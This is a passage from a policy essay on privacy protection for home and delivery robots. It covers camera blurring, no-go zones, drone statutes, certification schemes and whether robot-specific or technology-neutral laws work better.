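Blurring removes detail after the camera has captured it. Rueben and colleagues recommend blurring images in the firmware, the software built into the camera, so that the robot's operating system never receives the clear picture. A hacker who took over the rest of the robot would then get only the blurred picture. This would be particularly useful for remote operation. The robotics company Willow Garage ended a project in which remote users taught robots new tasks, partly because of privacy and security problems.

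*Real-Time Privacy Preservation for Robot Visual Perception* (2025) describes software that conceals chosen objects in a robot's video as it moves. The software preserved privacy 97% of the time on average in tests with videos of different lengths, and 94% in tests with privacy rules of varying complexity. Its developers report that the robot worked as well as before. But if the software failed on 3% of recordings, a household robot that made 20 recordings a day would expose something about four times a week.

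Stronger blurring can make a robot much worse at detecting objects. *Privacy-Preserving Computer Vision for Industry* (2025) compares ordinary blurring with software trained to hide private details while keeping what a particular task needs. In a test with a driverless factory vehicle, the object-detection score was about 0.6 with the trained software and below 0.2 with ordinary blurring at the same level of privacy. A third method, which detects sensitive areas and blurs only those, never reached that level of privacy. Small objects were the hardest to preserve, which would be a problem for a robot vacuum that has to avoid cables.

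This result supports the warning about regulating early. A statute requiring robots to blur people in 2017 might have committed manufacturers to a method that works poorly. A rule that set the required level of privacy and let engineers choose the method would have avoided this.

### No-go zones, shutters and robots without cameras

The households that Li and colleagues studied wanted some rooms to be off limits at certain times. They also liked the idea of fixed paths and a place for the robot to wait between jobs. A no-go zone prevents the robot from working in a room but only partly protects privacy there, since a robot in the hall can still see through an open bedroom door. A better design would also switch off the camera, or lower its resolution, when it faces a private room.

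Rueben and colleagues suggest mounting a robot's camera too low to see the tops of desks and tables, where people leave documents. That would suit a vacuum but not a humanoid that has to clear the table. A low camera can also still photograph people, as happened when an iRobot vacuum took a picture of a woman on the toilet.

Li and colleagues' participants also wanted physical camera covers, and cameras that turn on only after a spoken command. A software update can't open a cover that has to be opened by hand. Unlike a robot that steers only by camera, one that also has lidar can keep cleaning with the cover closed, though it may run over small objects such as socks. A law requiring usable covers would therefore push some makers to pay for a second means of navigation. Li and colleagues asked what people wanted and didn't measure how covers or schedules affect a robot's work.

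*Perception Is All You Need* (Kadem, 2026) goes furthest, proposing a robot with no sensors. It is a cardboard figure with hollow eye sockets and costs less than a dollar. People's brains expect faces to curve outwards, so the painted eyes should seem to follow anyone who moves. A parent or teacher would play stories through a speaker inside and pause them when the child's attention wandered. Kadem argues that a robot with a camera can comply with privacy law but will always be capable of surveillance, because companies can change its software.

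That argument is sound, but the cardboard robot avoids the problem by doing almost nothing, and Kadem had not yet tested it with children. It also conflicts with honest anthropomorphism, because its eyes appear to watch a child but cannot see.

A robot vacuum that steers by lidar instead of a camera can still be used to eavesdrop. In 2020, researchers in Singapore and Maryland showed that a hacked vacuum's lidar could detect the tiny vibrations that speech causes in nearby objects, such as a rubbish bin. Their software could recognise spoken digits about 90% of the time. Someone writing a list of forbidden sensors would not have anticipated this use of lidar.

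### Drone laws as a precedent

State drone laws are the main American example of privacy rules for one kind of robot. Calo (2011) predicted in *The Drone as Privacy Catalyst* that drones would revive privacy law in general. He argued that modern privacy violations are hard to picture because they happen when a distant server combines two pieces of data. In 1890, when Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis wrote the article that inspired American privacy law, readers could easily imagine a journalist with a camera in the bushes at a wedding. Calo thought a drone overhead would be just as easy to picture, and that the public reaction might force courts and legislators to reconsider the rules that allowed it. He acknowledged that a government could soften the reaction by introducing drones gradually, for example at large events that need extra security.

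Legislators did react, but mostly to drones. By 2015, Calo counted more than a dozen states with at least one law specifically about robots.

Florida's drone statute illustrates the gaps Calo complained about. Legislators passed it in 2013 to limit police and extended it to private users in 2015. It forbids using a drone to record private property, or the people on it, for surveillance that violates their reasonable expectation of privacy, unless they consent in writing. It expressly protects guests as well as owners and tenants. But it defines a drone as a powered aerial vehicle, so it doesn't cover a ground robot carrying the same camera.

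Deleting the word "aerial" from the statute would not make it suitable for robots on the ground. The statute presumes that people have privacy on their own property if nobody standing lawfully at ground level could see them. That works for a drone filming over a fence, but a delivery robot on the sidewalk records roughly what a pedestrian can see, so the presumption would do little to limit it. Inside the home, requiring written consent from every guest would raise the same difficulties as Illinois's biometric law. Legislators wrote these rules for cameras overhead, and a household robot raises different questions, such as which rooms it may enter and where its pictures go.

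Drone laws offer more encouraging evidence that privacy rules can survive First Amendment challenges. Journalists challenged a 2013 Texas law that restricts drone photography of private property. A trial judge struck down much of the law in 2022, but a federal appeals court reversed that decision in 2023. Robot makers claiming a right to record inside homes would presumably have a weaker case than the journalists did.

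### Robot laws about other things

Other robot laws have had little to do with what the machines record. Virginia passed the first state law on sidewalk delivery robots in 2017, and many states followed. These laws mostly limit weight and speed and require insurance. A Massachusetts bill first filed in 2023 came closer to a privacy rule. It would have required police to get a warrant before using a robot in situations where an officer would need a warrant, and it would have banned weapons on robots. Boston Dynamics, which makes robot dogs, supported the bill. Its warrant rule applied to police, however, and would not have limited what the maker of a robot vacuum collects.

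Federal measures have often focused on where a machine comes from. The American Security Drone Act of 2023 restricts federal agencies from buying drones made by companies linked to China and certain other countries. The Federal Communications Commission's 2026 restrictions on foreign-made robots follow similar reasoning. Such measures differ from privacy rules, which would still apply if the manufacturer became American and changed nothing about the robot.

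A ban on robots from certain countries can protect buyers' privacy by keeping out a humanoid that secretly sends data to servers abroad, as researchers said Unitree's G1 did. But such a ban gives no manufacturer a reason to use a lower-resolution camera.

### Ways to require private design

Legislators and regulators could require or encourage these designs in several ways:

| Method | Existing example | Main limitation |
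|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standard | A 2023 international standard on privacy by design for consumer products | Companies can ignore it |
| FTC order | The Ring settlement | Binds one company, usually after the harm |
| Procurement rule | A 2020 law on the security of connected devices that federal agencies buy | Does not directly cover robots people buy for themselves |
| Product certification | The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act | Requires a test of what data a product needs |
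| Robot-specific statute | State drone laws | Depends on how legislators define a robot |
| Federal robotics commission | None; Calo proposed one in 2014 | Would mainly advise |

Voluntary standards can spread good practice quickly. Under the robotics privacy framework that Relford described for IAPP, engineers should protect people's identities unless the robot has a specific need to identify them, and robots should have extra safeguards near playgrounds and hospitals. But a company that profits from detailed video has little reason to follow such advice if its competitors do not.

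The FTC can require a company that has broken the law to follow good practice. For example, it could order a robot maker to process video on the device, though after the LabMD ruling it would have to specify precisely what that means. The order would not apply to other makers' robots.

Procurement rules could help some of the people least able to refuse a robot. A public hospital or a state-run nursing home could decline to buy any robot that sends clear pictures of residents to its maker. A resident with dementia would benefit without having to understand the choice. If enough institutions refused such robots, manufacturers might find it cheaper to sell the more private design to everyone.

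Certification reaches further because it can apply before a product goes on sale. From December 2027, Europe's Cyber Resilience Act is due to require most connected products to process only the data necessary for their intended purpose, whatever the size of the manufacturer. Manufacturers will assess most ordinary products themselves, and which data counts as necessary will still depend on how they describe the product's purpose. The closest American equivalent is the U.S. Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary label that the Federal Communications Commission created in 2024. Because the label concerns security, a robot vacuum could qualify even if it filmed far more than it needed to.

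Certifiers would also need a way to measure privacy. They could adapt the test that Huang, Daniel and colleagues used, and check whether software can read a bank card from the data a robot sends. Xu and Ayday's results suggest that certifiers would have to test for several risks, because data that hides one kind of information may still reveal another. Certifiers would also have to set a minimum safety standard, so that no company made its robot more private by making it worse at avoiding people.

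### A federal robotics commission

Designing such tests takes engineers, and few privacy regulators employ roboticists. In a 2014 paper for the Brookings Institution, Calo proposed a federal robotics commission. It would hire technical experts, advise other agencies, bring together industry and academics, and support research, but it would not take over the work of existing regulators. One of his examples was the Department of Transportation, which had to turn to NASA engineers to investigate whether faulty software had made Toyota cars accelerate suddenly.

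The policy analyst Adam Thierer objected that a robotics agency would encourage precautionary rules, which hold back useful products before anyone has shown they do harm. This is a fair worry about an agency that licenses robots, but Calo's commission would mainly give advice. A more practical objection is that each agency could hire its own roboticists. The FTC would then have experts who also understood its law, though several agencies would compete for the same few people.

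Kaminski (2015), in *Who Regulates the Robots?*, reviewed Hartzog's case for the FTC and thought that naming any one regulator as the best might be counterproductive. She cited Meg Jones's point that the FTC is poorly equipped for an "Internet of Other People's Things", in which devices affect people who never bought them. A commission could help by working out how a robot should treat guests, but another body would still need the power to make companies comply.

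### Robot-specific or technology-neutral rules

A technology-neutral law applies the same rule to a robot, a doorbell and a speaker. It is harder to avoid, because companies gain nothing by arguing about what their product is. It also lasts longer, as Florida's definition of a drone suggests. If a state required every robot to use low-resolution cameras, a company could put ordinary cameras on the walls and use them to steer a robot that had none. The company could then say that its robot complied, even though the household would be watched more closely than before.

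Robots are also hard to define. A machine that senses, processes and acts on the world could be a humanoid, an automatic door or a car with emergency braking. A broad definition would impose household privacy rules on machines that do not need them, and a narrow one would soon be out of date.

A general duty to use "reasonable" privacy design would cover all these products, but it would give a robot maker little idea of what to build. Robot-specific rules can be concrete. For example, they could require that anyone in a room be able to make the robot leave.

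The two approaches can be combined. A general statute could limit what any device in the home sends to a company, and a certification body could publish detailed tests for robots and update them as sensors improve. Legislators would need separate robot rules only for what depends on movement, such as off-limits rooms, doors the robot may open, and a way for guests to stop it. A mistake in these few rules would do less damage than a mistake in the definition on which the whole law depends.

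Both kinds of rule still involve technical compromises. The low-resolution system lost about nine points in unfamiliar rooms, and simplified obstacle shapes made collisions harder to detect. Those losses may only make a vacuum miss a patch of carpet, but they could lead a humanoid carrying hot soup to injure a child. A regulator might reasonably allow the humanoid a better camera for steering and require that the images stay on the robot.
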